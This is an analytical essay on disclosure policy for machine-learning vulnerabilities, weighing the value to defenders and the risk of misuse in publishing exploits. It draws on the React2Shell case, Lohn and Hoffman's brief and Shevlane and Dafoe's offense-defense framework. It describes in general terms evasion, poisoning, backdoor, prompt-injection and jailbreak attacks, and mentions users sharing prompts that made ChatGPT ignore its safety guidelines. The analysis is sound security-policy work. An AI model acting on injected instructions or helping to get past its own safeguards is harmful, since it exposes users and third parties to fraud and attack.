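# Publishing proof-of-concept exploits for machine-learning vulnerabilities: value to defenders and risk of misuse

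## Proof-of-concept exploits and the 2022 proposal to publish more of them

A proof-of-concept exploit is code, or sometimes just an input, that shows a weakness in a computer system is real and exploitable. Security researchers write these exploits to convince vendors and to help defenders test their systems. Attackers can run the same code, so researchers and vendors have long argued about whether to publish it, when, and in how much detail. Disclosure practices developed around ordinary software. In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) proposed that disclosures include exploits more often for machine learning than for ordinary software, because defenders need them more and attackers gain less from them.

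### An ordinary bug, from discovery to patch

React is an open-source library that many websites use to build their pages. One part of it, React Server Components, lets a visitor's browser call a function on the website's server. React turns the call into a web request, then turns the request back into a function call on the server. In late 2025, that second step had a flaw that let attackers with no account or password run their own code on the server by sending a malicious request (React, 2025). The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum, on the industry's severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

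A guide from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of such flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". On a React site, the mostly implicit policy is that strangers may not run programs on the server. The guide defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. An exploit written to show that a vulnerability exists is a proof of concept.

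Lachlan Davidson reported the React flaw on 29 November 2025 through Meta's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such reports. Meta's researchers confirmed it the next day. By 1 December the React team had a fix and was working with hosting providers and other open-source projects to check it and put temporary protections in place. On 3 December the team released the fix and announced the flaw as CVE-2025-55182, its identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The fix was a patch, which removes the vulnerability. React told its users not to rely on the hosting providers' protections, which were mitigations and only make a vulnerability harder to use or less harmful.

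This sequence is called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor first and makes the details public only after an embargo, a delay that the two agree on. The React embargo lasted four days. Vendors often get much longer, up to 90 days by a custom that Google's Project Zero made popular, as The Decoder reports in *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. The same article describes security expert Himanshu Anand's objection that the custom rests on outdated assumptions, including that a bug's finder is probably the only person who has spotted it.

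An embargo determines when the public learns of a flaw, but how much to disclose is a separate choice. In *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, CERT/CC distinguishes no disclosure, limited disclosure (which withholds the exploit code or other technical details to allow time for a fix) and full disclosure, which includes the exploit. Coordinated disclosure also usually omits the proof of concept, to slow attackers down. Lohn and Hoffman want to change that default for machine learning.

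The React team and Davidson at first followed the default of withholding details. The announcement named the flaw and the fix and promised further details once the rollout was complete. Davidson (2025) wrote on his page about the bug, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, that he was giving people time to patch. Within hours, other people published exploits, most of which did not work. Davidson warned that defenders might run one of these, see nothing happen and wrongly conclude that they were safe. A genuine exploit was circulating about 30 hours after the announcement, and Davidson released his own several hours later. VulnCheck, a company that reviews exploits by hand before adding them to its database, had accepted 128 exploits from GitHub and rejected 127 by noon on 10 December.

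Attackers began before the genuine exploit was available. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reported scanning and attempted exploitation within hours of the announcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* reported that Amazon's cloud division saw many attackers trying public exploits that do not work in practice. Other attempts succeeded. Japan's computer emergency team, JPCERT/CC, received multiple incident reports. Its *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) described one case in which several groups of attackers used the flaw within a short period and someone defaced the victim's website. Security people call it exploitation in the wild when real attackers use a vulnerability against real targets.

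React's announcement said that versions 19.0, 19.1.0, 19.1.1 and 19.2.0 of the affected packages had the flaw and that versions 19.0.1, 19.1.2 and 19.2.1 did not. This was the most useful information in the announcement for defenders, because an administrator could look up the installed version and tell fairly reliably whether to act, without running an exploit.

### The main attacks on machine learning

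Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data, and its developers often cannot identify the part of it that produces a given mistake. A machine-learning vulnerability is a weakness that comes from the trained model's behaviour or from how developers have connected it to other components. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates predictive systems, which classify or score things, from generative ones, which produce text or images. The attacks relevant to the publication debate are listed below.

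In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model alone and alters an input so that the model misjudges it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that made a classifier mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, and others that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. An attacker with white-box access can inspect the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and calculate which small change will do the most damage. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, but can build the attack on a different model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

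Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds tampered examples to the training data so that the model performs badly overall or makes errors on chosen targets. In a backdoor attack, which is a form of poisoning, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose in advance.

An attacker may also want to steal a model or information about its training data. With enough well-chosen queries, an attacker can build a working copy of someone else's model, a technique called model extraction. Other techniques recover parts of the training data or establish whether a particular person's record was in it.

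Language models brought two further kinds of attack, prompt injection and jailbreaks. Prompt injection is text hidden in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes the model follow a third party's instructions. The user is normally the victim, and the damage can spread to whatever the model has access to. (Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and have a separate, broader entry for prompt injection.) In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and uses an input that gets the model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.

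Machine-learning systems also run on ordinary software, and some bugs in that software let an attacker into the computer that hosts the model. Lohn and Hoffman count exploiting these bugs as an attack on machine learning, but for the purposes of disclosure the bugs are like the React flaw. A programmer can find the faulty code, correct it and give the corrected version a number. Most of the reasons for treating machine learning differently do not apply to these bugs.

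### Lohn and Hoffman's four differences

Lohn and Hoffman examined how existing disclosure policies would handle a set of typical machine-learning vulnerabilities. They identified four differences from ordinary software and noted that each has exceptions.

Lohn and Hoffman start from the claim that patches are harder to make for machine learning than for ordinary software. A programming mistake can usually be fixed with a small local change, but a model's tendency to misread subtly altered images isn't located in any one place. They cite the winning entry in a competition to make image classifiers more robust. Its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, it needed additional training on more than a billion images, and altered images still fooled it more than half the time. Retraining can also cost too much. When OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, it chose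 not to spend an estimated $4.6 million on retraining. (That bug was an error in preparing the dataset rather than an opening for attackers, so the example is evidence about cost only.) Some flaws in ordinary computing have also been hard to patch. Fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, the processor flaws of 2018, came slowly and made machines run slower. Lohn and Hoffman argue that such difficulties, exceptional in ordinary computing, may be normal for machine learning, while official guidance still treats a patch as the expected outcome.

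Many systems in use will therefore be inherently vulnerable, meaning that they have weaknesses the vendor knows about and cannot or will not fix. Lohn and Hoffman note that a fix may not exist, may be expensive or may reduce performance, and that a defence against one attack can make another easier. For example, training a classifier to resist images that hide a tank may make it easier to produce images in which it detects a tank where there is none. In such cases it may be best not to patch. Lohn and Hoffman compare users of inherently vulnerable systems to Britain's National Health Service, which the WannaCry attack hit hard in 2017 because it still ran old Windows XP machines with no patch available. The British government does not disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", reasoning that fixing one flaw brings no security benefit. If governments applied that reasoning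 to machine learning, many users would never learn of the risks they were taking. Lohn and Hoffman want disclosures to address users and their security teams as well as vendors, since users are the ones who can add a second sensor or switch a feature off.

A vulnerability can also be specific to one user's model. Speech recognition works best when it has adapted to its owner's voice, and a system that detects suspicious network activity works best when it has learned what is normal on that network. Two customers who start from the same base model may therefore end up with different models, so that a face image crafted to unlock one phone doesn't unlock another. With ordinary software, a security team can use version numbers to identify vulnerable systems. It can also check that nobody has tampered with a patch by comparing the file's digital fingerprint (a short code computed from its contents)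 with the one the vendor published. If every copy of a model is slightly different, it is harder to find out who is vulnerable, write one patch for everyone, and check that the patch worked.

The fourth difference, according to Lohn and Hoffman, is that exploits are less practically useful in machine learning. They say these exploits are brittle, have high failure rates, and have caused less disruption in the world than laboratory results would suggest. Researchers tend to assume that an attacker can do the hard parts, such as getting access to the system or physically making the alteration, rather than demonstrate them. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher to hide it from a system that identifies objects in images. The deception fails if one badly shaded angle lets the system detect the launcher in a single frame.

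Suppose, as an invented example, that the pattern fools the system in 99 frames out of 100 and, unrealistically, that each frame is independent of the others. The chance of staying hidden for *n* frames is then 0.99 to the power *n*. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second is 300 frames, and 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05, so an exploit that works on 99 percent of frames in the laboratory would keep the launcher hidden for the full ten seconds only about one time in 20.

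The calculation favors an attacker who needs only one success and can retry without penalty. If the tries are again assumed to be independent, an input that works once in 100 tries has about a 95 percent chance of working at least once in 300. Brittleness protects the defender when the attacker has to succeed continuously or suffers consequences for failing. Both conditions hold for the missile launcher. Lohn and Hoffman do not discuss cases where neither holds, such as a spammer trying variants of a message against a filter.

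They say that a proof of concept in machine learning typically aims to show that an attack is "not impossible", while one in traditional digital security typically meets a higher standard by showing that the attack is possible in some favourable conditions. A conventional exploit runs against an actual copy of the program, though perhaps one in a convenient configuration. A machine-learning exploit may have worked only against a model on the researcher's own computer, with access that no outsider would have.

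The higher bar is still not very high. Older versions of the CVSS severity scale, which CERT/CC reproduces in *Exploit Maturity*, define an ordinary proof of concept as code that does not work in all situations and may need substantial hand tuning by a skilled attacker. They put reliable code in separate, higher grades. VulnCheck rejected about half of the React exploits it reviewed. A fair comparison has to set working machine-learning exploits against conventional proofs of concept as they are, including unfinished ones, which Lohn and Hoffman do not do.

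### The argument in two premises

From these differences Lohn and Hoffman draw several recommendations, among them better risk assessment and more work on mitigations. The one at issue here is that disclosures should give priority to proof-of-concept exploits. Laid out step by step, the reasoning runs:

1. *The testing premise.* Testers need the exploit, because a version check cannot settle whether a customised model is vulnerable.
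2. *The misuse premise.* Attackers gain little from the exploit, because machine-learning exploits seldom work well in practice.
3. *The conclusion.* Publishing the exploit is less risky for machine learning than for ordinary software, and disclosures should include it more often.

The argument for publication needs both premises. If testers gained nothing from exploits, publishing them would have no benefit, even if attackers gained little. If attackers could use the exploits well, a researcher might do better to share them privately with security teams, and testers' need for exploits doesn't rule that out. Opponents of publication would add that even a weak exploit can save an attacker work.

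The premises are also in some tension. The more specific an exploit is to one model, the less useful it is against others, for testers as well as attackers. If a researcher publishes one altered image that fools one classifier, and a company finds that the image does not fool its own customised classifier, the company has learned very little, because a slightly different image might have worked. The company needs code that can generate a new altered image for each model, but that code is also more useful to an attacker. Lohn and Hoffman's position still holds if testers can get more out of the code than attackers can, which is plausible where testers have white-box access to their own system and attackers do not. They do not make this argument explicitly, and they use the term "exploit" for both a single input and the code that generates new ones.

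**Evidence on the testing premise.** The cleanest test would give several teams the same customised models and a written description of a vulnerability, but give only some teams the exploit. It would then compare how accurately each team judged which models were at risk. A clear advantage for the teams with the exploit would support the premise. The premise would be weaker if nearly all the customised models shared their base model's weakness, because teams could then identify the models at risk from the base model's name and version. It would also be weaker if a general set of security tests worked as well as the exploit.

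Cattell and Ghosh's (2024) observation that flaws in machine-learning models, unlike ordinary software flaws, have to meet thresholds of statistical validity supports the premise. One wrong answer may be chance, so a tester wants to measure how often an attack succeeds over many trials, which is hard without an exploit to run. But version checks are less decisive for ordinary software than Lohn and Hoffman imply. CERT/CC's guide distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it, since a particular installation may lack the configuration that an attack requires. Davidson found the same with React. Some hosting providers had added protections that made sites safe despite their vulnerable version numbers, and scanners probably produced many false alarms. Many automatic tools also missed the copy of React included in the popular framework Next.js. The two kinds of software differ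 in degree, and how much they differ is an empirical question.

**Evidence on the misuse premise.** Success rates outside the laboratory are the useful measurements here. The premise would gain support if researchers ran published exploits unchanged against products in use and mostly failed. Incident records showing that attackers ignore the published research and use cruder methods would also support it, though only a little where victims cannot notice an attack. High success rates against deployed products would count against the premise, as would a record of attackers reusing published code or a rise in attacks after its release. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that attacks on machine learning "have been demonstrated under real-world conditions" and that their impacts have been increasing steadily. This weakens the claim that exploits work only in the laboratory, but it does not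 establish that criminals use them, because researchers may have carried out the demonstrations.

Lohn and Hoffman offer reasoning and examples but almost no measurements. The figures in their brief concern the cost and weakness of defences. They give no success rate for any exploit in the field and no count of attackers who used one, and they do not compare testers with and without an exploit. They write that it is too early to know whether machine-learning vulnerabilities will matter as much as conventional ones.

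Their examples also reflect when the brief was written. It appeared in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and deals mainly with image classifiers, face and speech recognition, and network monitoring. It mentions GPT-3 only as a model that was expensive to retrain, and it doesn't mention prompt injection or jailbreaks. Both premises look weaker for chatbots and for agents, which are language models that can act through other software. Millions of people may use the same hosted model, so a weakness in it need not be specific to one user or company, although each company adds its own instructions and tools. A jailbreak is text that reaches the model exactly as typed, so it doesn't face the physical obstacles that defeat the painted launcher, such as shade, viewing angle and a second sensor.

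## Theory: who gains when an exploit is published

Lohn and Hoffman weigh how much an exploit helps testers against how much it helps attackers. Two years earlier, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) had set out a general way to make that comparison in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Both pairs of authors think the weaknesses they study are harder to patch than ordinary bugs. But Lohn and Hoffman want disclosures to include more exploits, while Shevlane and Dafoe think openness probably has fewer security benefits in AI research than in computer security.

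Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to an argument over GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared they would be used to write fake reviews and fake news. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics of the decision also made comparisons with computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students who built and published their own version, pointed out that the delay before publishing a software flaw is often only about a month, whereas OpenAI's lasted several months. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that people in this debate were taking conclusions that hold for software and applying them to AI, where they might not hold.

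In international relations, the offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the idea to knowledge by comparing how much a given piece of it helps each side. They count only effects on security, not scientific progress, economic growth or public scrutiny of laboratories, so a publication that does badly on their test may still be worth making.

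### What attackers gain

Publication helps only those attackers who would not have had the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term counterfactual possession for cases where an attacker would have obtained it without the publication, by discovering it, hearing of it from other attackers, or reading it in another researcher's publication. Researchers often cite that last possibility to justify publishing, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard it and ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make. Otherwise, a whole field could publish something harmful while each member correctly said that a colleague would have done it.

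They consider counterfactual possession likely for ordinary software flaws, because there is a constant supply of them and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. It has probably become more likely since. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) points to work in both the United States and China on AI systems that find vulnerabilities. For machine-learning vulnerabilities, the likelihood depends on the attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) notes that soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, its users were working together on prompts that made it ignore its safety guidelines. A researcher who published one more such prompt would have told them little. By contrast, few people would have independently found an attack that takes weeks of calculation on a model's parameters.

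Attackers also have to be able to absorb and apply what they read. Some never look at research papers, and others understand a paper but lack the equipment, money or further knowledge the attack requires. Shevlane and Dafoe use *sufficiency* to mean how much of what an attacker needs the publication provides. Lohn and Hoffman's misuse premise is mainly a claim about sufficiency. Their missile-launcher pattern, for example, leaves most of the practical work to the attacker, but an incomplete exploit like this can still be valuable to a group that has already done that work.

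These two factors mean that attackers of middling ability gain most, because the least able cannot use the knowledge and the most able would have found it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, the zone extends up to include almost every capable attacker. Exploit code extends it down to "script kiddies", who run other people's tools without understanding them.

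Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers with skill levels from 1 to 100, one at each level. Discovering a certain attack takes a skill level above 80, carrying it out from a written description takes one above 60, and running finished code takes one above 40. If nobody publishes anything, 20 people can attack. A written description raises the number to 40, and code raises it to 60. The 20 who need the code are the least skilled of the 60. In reality, there are probably more people at the lower levels than at the higher ones, in which case code would add more than 20 attackers.

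Withholding the code may only delay misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a paper without code often prompts further work that makes the method easier to use, as React's developers found.

### What defenders gain

Defenders may also have the knowledge already. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and may be more likely than any attacker to discover a new way of misusing its platform. They also distinguish knowledge that helps defenders build a solution from knowledge that only alerts them to a problem. An alert is very useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which ones matter, but not when there is one obvious attack that everybody knows. By that standard, a new paper showing that altered images can fool classifiers would not alert defenders to a new problem, but a paper showing that a particular spam filter lets through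 a particular kind of message might.

Publishing an exploit can lead people who would never have heard of a private report to work on the problem. This matters most when the vendor is uninterested. Vendors differ a good deal in whether they acknowledge AI-specific vulnerabilities at all, according to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025).

Efforts to find a fix may fail because some problems have no good solution. Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether a superficial change would remove the weakness or whether it is fundamental to the system, whether defenders can detect the attack, and whether detection is enough to stop or deter it. A solution also has to reach the people who need it. This is easy when one organisation can impose it centrally or when computers update themselves, and hard when thousands of people each have to replace a piece of hardware.

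Ordinary software does well on both counts, because vendors can often write a patch within weeks and deliver it through automatic updates. Locks do badly on both. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He wrote that nothing simple would fully prevent the attack except giving up master keys, and building owners worldwide would have had to make that change by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but publishing such methods was normal in computer security, his own field. Shevlane and Dafoe see the dispute as a clash between two fields whose norms developed around different kinds of flaw.

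A machine-learning vulnerability, like the weakness in master-keyed locks, often lies in the basic design. But the vulnerable component is software, so someone can usually change the system around it without visiting every building, as replacing locks would require.

Machine learning also differs from locks in a way that favours publication. The owner of a building with master keys knows it has them, but the owner of a customised classifier does not know whether a new attack works on it and may need the exploit to find out. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss publications that help defenders find a solution or warn them of a problem, but not publications that let each defender measure the problem on their own system, which is the benefit that matters most to Lohn and Hoffman.

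### From misuse of AI to attacks on models

Shevlane and Dafoe mostly had in mind people who use AI to harm others, rather than people who attack AI systems. In one of their cases, criminals committed fraud by using artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The fraud exploited people's useful habit of recognising each other by voice, which can't be patched. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse tends to exploit social arrangements of this kind, which are harder to change than computers. They tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases" in AI research, and more often than in computer security.

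That verdict does not apply directly to attacks on models. When someone disguises a malicious program to get it past a machine-learning filter, the target is a computer system whose owner can add another check. The factors still apply, because they concern what attackers and defenders know and what they can do about it, whatever the target.

Two of their warnings apply almost unchanged to model attacks. One comes from Grover, a fake-news generator that researchers at the University of Washington built partly to detect fake news. The researchers ran Grover's articles through their detector and kept only those that passed. These articles were harder to detect until the researchers retrained the detector on many of them. An attacker with a copy of any published defence can do the same, trying inputs in private and using only the ones that get through. Because of this simple form of adaptive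 attack, publishing a mitigation along with the exploit may weaken the mitigation.

Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against judging a paper by the weaknesses of one model, and recommend assessing the line of research to which it contributes. Some people objected to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, arguing that its text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but later research had already begun to remove that limitation by the time Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. Lohn and Hoffman's misuse premise is open to the same criticism, because it describes how machine-learning exploits performed in early 2022, and an unreliable exploit can be developed into a reliable one.

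### What follows when there is no patch

If no patch is coming, there is no natural date for an embargo to end, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from this.

Lohn and Hoffman infer that researchers must tell users about vulnerabilities. They list three situations in which vulnerabilities are now sometimes kept secret: when a patch is impossible, when a patch would not reach many people, and when the software already has other known, unpatched flaws. All three may be common in machine learning. They argue that disclosure would make sense in each situation if its aim were to help people mitigate vulnerabilities rather than patch them.

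Participants disagreed on the same question at a July 2022 workshop that Lohn helped organise, held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a Stanford programme. Musser and colleagues report that one participant suggested the lack of patches might make more secrecy desirable, since disclosing a flaw with no patch increases the risk that someone exploits it. Another replied that users should know about inherent weaknesses so that they can apply mitigations in time. On this view, a short period of secrecy is worthwhile mainly because it encourages vendors to produce patches, and it loses its justification when they cannot. The participants reached no consensus on whether or how coordinated disclosure should change, though many stressed that transparency should not mean telling the public about every vulnerability.

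Each participant is right about some systems. A phone owner who learns that face unlocking is easy to fool can switch to a passcode, so secrecy would deprive the owner of a simple and effective mitigation. A hospital that depends on a diagnostic model may have no alternative to it, and publishing an attack would then inform attackers without helping the hospital much. The effect of publication therefore depends partly on whether users can protect themselves and how many of them would.

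Even where users have a good mitigation, the second participant's argument supports disclosing the vulnerability but not publishing the exploit. The phone owner can switch off face unlocking after reading a one-line warning. Lohn and Hoffman need their premise about testing to justify publishing the code as well.

Britain's policy adds a third position. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, finds flaws in other people's technology and uses its Equities Process to decide whether to disclose each one or keep it for intelligence work. GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre (2018) published the process for the first time. An outside watchdog, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), oversees it, and has done so on a statutory basis since December 2022. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, GCHQ always starts from the position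 that disclosure is in the national interest. Under the policy described in IPCO's *The Equities Process*, keeping a flaw secret requires a "clear and overriding" benefit to national security. GCHQ makes an exception, cited by Lohn and Hoffman, for inherently vulnerable software. It keeps those flaws to itself because it sees no security benefit in fixing just one.

The argument is right that if attackers have ten ways into a system, closing one leaves nine. But attackers who know nine ways in also gain little from learning a tenth, so the argument only gives a reason for indifference about disclosure. Justifying secrecy takes a further reason, such as GCHQ's own wish to use the flaw, or an exploit much easier to use than the other nine. Users who learn that a system is beyond repair can also replace it, which the argument leaves out. Jake Moore of the security company ESET made a related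 objection in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, saying that companies unaware of their weaknesses give criminals many opportunities. He cited EternalBlue, an American intelligence exploit used in the WannaCry attack. However, the vendor was able to fix the flaw EternalBlue used, so the example counts more against secrecy in general than against this part of the British policy.

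By 2018, researchers were asking whether to presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure, which would remove the need to warn vendors privately about each new flaw. If owners presumed this, news that a model has a weakness would be of little use to them, and they would have less reason to wait for it before adding safeguards. They would still not know how often a given attack succeeds on their own system or how much it costs an attacker to try, both of which are easier to measure with an exploit.

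### A break-even calculation

The following example, with invented numbers, illustrates how much defenders must improve to make up for the attackers that publication adds. It uses the 20 people who could discover the attack themselves and the 60 who could run finished code.

Before publication, each of the 20 attackers makes 100 attempts, and one attempt in 100 succeeds:

20 attackers × 100 attempts × 0.01 = 20 successes

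Publication triples the number of attackers to 60. If nothing else changed there would be 60 successes. To get back to 20, defenders have to use the exploit to reduce the success rate to *p*, where

60 × 100 × *p* = 20, so *p* ≈ 0.0033, or about 0.33 percent.

Defenders must therefore stop two-thirds of the attempts that used to succeed. More generally, if publication multiplies the number of attackers by *m*, defenders break even when they cut the success rate to 1/*m* of what it was. The starting rate cancels out. An attack that works half the time has the same break-even condition as one that works once in 100 tries, although the number of successes is very different:

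| Starting success rate | Successes before publication | Break-even success rate | Successes after publication if defenders only halve the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 0.33% | 30 |
| 10% | 200 | 3.3% | 300 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 16.7% | 1,500 |

In every row, halving the rate still leaves 50 percent more successes than before, which means 10 extra with the unreliable exploit and 500 with the reliable one. Unreliability makes the effect of publication smaller, but it does not determine whether that effect is helpful or harmful. Lohn and Hoffman can reasonably say that publishing a weak exploit is less risky than publishing a strong one, but an exploit's weakness is not enough to show that publishing it is a good idea.

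The comparison changes slightly if the researcher will publish a written description anyway. The description already enables 40 people to attack, and adding the code raises this to 60, or 1.5 times as many. To offset that increase, the code must help defenders enough to cut the attackers' success rate to two-thirds of what it would be with the description alone.

The result assumes that all attackers try equally often and are equally skilled, that every success does the same damage, and that publication changes only the number of attackers and their success rate. Most importantly, it assumes that the starting success rate doesn't affect how many attackers join or how much defenders improve. This last assumption is doubtful, and rejecting it is the best defence of Lohn and Hoffman's position. Suppose each attempt costs the attacker money, counting the risk of arrest as part of that sum. At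 a success rate of 1 percent, an attack is worth trying only if a success brings in more than 100 times the cost of an attempt. At 50 percent, a success has to bring in only a little more than twice the cost. An unreliable exploit may therefore attract hardly any new attackers, in which case defenders need only a small improvement to come out ahead. This defence is weaker where attempts cost almost nothing, as when someone types prompts into a free chatbot.

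The rule also fails when an attack has to succeed many times in a row. The invented launcher pattern in the previous section, for example, had to fool the camera in 300 consecutive frames. To offset three times as many attackers, defenders would only need to lower the attack's per-frame success rate from 99 percent to about 98.6 percent. Small improvements in a detector help a great deal in such cases, but much less when a single success does all the damage, for instance by extracting a password that then spreads. At least one success is practically certain with 2,000 attempts at a 1 percent success rate, and also with 6,000 attempts at 0.33 percent.

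Timing can also reverse the result. Suppose the original 20 successes are per month, and defenders take two months to make use of the published exploit. Attackers have 60 successes in each of those months, 80 more in total than without publication. Defenders then reduce the success rate to 0.2 percent, well below break-even, which leaves attackers with 12 successes a month instead of 20. At that rate, it takes another ten months to offset the extra 80.

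Finally, *m* should compare the world with publication to the world without it, because the number of attackers can change in both. If word of the attack would have spread privately and doubled their number to 40 anyway, publication multiplies it by only 1.5, and the break-even rate rises from 0.33 to 0.67 percent. Likewise, a mitigation that defenders would have found without the exploit should not count as a benefit of publication.

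### Hosted, downloaded and customised models

Some models run only on one company's computers, and customers reach them over the internet. The company can respond to an exploit centrally by retraining the model, filtering inputs, closing accounts and searching its logs for the attack. It can do all of this after a private report, so publishing the exploit on the same day would help attackers without helping the company much. The case for publishing is stronger once the company has acted or declined to act. Customers may then want to test products they have built on the model, and outsiders may want to check the company's claim that its mitigation works.

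Other developers release their models' parameters (weights) for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards. An improved version reaches only the operators who choose to install it, and the developer may not know who they are, so a private report leaves most defenders uninformed. This is a strong reason to disclose the vulnerability publicly. Whether to publish the exploit is harder to decide, because it keeps working for as long as anyone runs an old copy, and attackers can download the same weights and refine the attack on their own machines with white-box access. That access also makes it more likely that they would have found the attack without help. Much depends on how many operators install a mitigation. In the example above, with three times as many attackers choosing targets at random, two-thirds of the operators would have to install a *perfect* mitigation just to break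 even, and real attackers would look for the operators who had not.

Lohn and Hoffman's argument works best for customised models. Musser and colleagues agree that when organisations adapt a central model, attacks may not transfer well from one version to another, and they add that mitigations may not either. The supplier of the base model then cannot test or repair every version, so each user's security team has to test and repair its own. That team has white-box access to its model, so it can get more out of attack-generating code than an outsider can, at least if it has the skill to run it. A small firm with no security team gets nothing from the code directly. If a model keeps learning from new data, an attack that works this month may fail next month, and test results go out of date just as quickly.

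This advantage disappears if customised models keep the base model's weaknesses. An attacker could then build the attack on a public copy of the base model and use it against every version derived from it, as in the case of downloaded weights. Many products combine the settings. For example, a bank may add its own instructions and documents to a model that another company hosts. The hosting company can then repair the model, but only the bank can test the whole product.

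### When the victims are third parties

When an evasion attack gets past a company's malware filter, the company suffers the harm. It can decide how much risk to accept, pay for a second filter, or stop using the product. Lohn and Hoffman rely on this when they propose that future guidance focus on informing the people who accept the risk. Prompt injection is mostly similar, because its usual victim is the user, who can at least limit what the model can access.

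The argument that disclosure lets users protect themselves does not fit jailbreaks, because the person harmed is someone other than the user, such as the target of a fraud that the model helped to write. That person may never have used the model and has no setting to change, while the users who learn about the jailbreak are potential attackers. In this respect, jailbreaks are closer to the misuse cases that Shevlane and Dafoe studied than to other attacks on models, so their more pessimistic verdict on disclosure applies more strongly. They remark that computer security people like to say that disclosure lets users decide for themselves, and that this sounds less empowering when it leaves people with a problem that has no good solution.

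Jailbreaks are unlikely to have complete solutions, because a model that can write a persuasive letter can also write a fraudulent one. *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, the title of a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026), describes this difficulty well. Partial mitigations exist for hosted models, but only the developer can apply them, so reporting a jailbreak privately to the affected developers achieves most of the defensive benefit of publishing it, as long as they respond. Publishing a jailbreak does not protect a downloaded model, because the person who wants the forbidden help controls the copy and will not install a mitigation. Publication may also give that person little, since someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

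The harm from a jailbreak ranges from an offensive joke to real help with a serious crime. Like unreliability, severity affects how much publication matters, but not whether its effects are good or bad. Publishing minor jailbreaks that users already share changes little and gives researchers something to compare models with. Publishing a new jailbreak that reliably unlocks dangerous help benefits attackers who could not have found it themselves, and does not help the people at risk.

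## Records from ordinary software: what follows the release of exploit code

Lohn and Hoffman's claim that publishing is less risky for machine learning than for ordinary software means little without a measure of the risk for ordinary software. The break-even calculation in the previous section used invented numbers for how many attackers publication adds. Real records exist for ordinary software, but they are all observational. Researchers did not randomly choose which exploits to release. They compared flaws whose exploit code was released with flaws whose code was not, or attacks before an announcement with attacks after it.

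### How often exploit code comes out

Most software flaws never get a public exploit. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (2020), Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues checked 75,807 CVEs from a six-year period against two common exploit repositories and found code for 3,164, or about 4 percent. The median delay before code appeared was two days, but the mean was 91 days because a minority of exploits appeared much later. Some categories of flaw were far more likely than others to get an exploit, while a higher severity score raised the chance only slightly.

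Other counts are higher. Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned a series of studies from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. One of them, *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7*, reports public exploit code for 6.5 percent of nearly 60,000 CVEs published from 2017 to 2020, and for 22.4 percent of an older set that goes back to 1999. The share fell partly because the CVE programme expanded in 2017 and began cataloguing many more flaws. Even so, few flaws in ordinary software had public exploit code in the years before Lohn and Hoffman wrote.

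### Attacks before and after disclosure

A zero-day attack uses a flaw that nobody has yet disclosed. To find such attacks after the fact, Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, took malicious files known to exploit particular flaws and searched for them in download records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products. If a file had appeared on a computer before the flaw it exploited became public, attackers had been using that flaw in secret. Bilge and Dumitras found 18 such flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, which attackers had exploited in secret for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, depending on the flaw.

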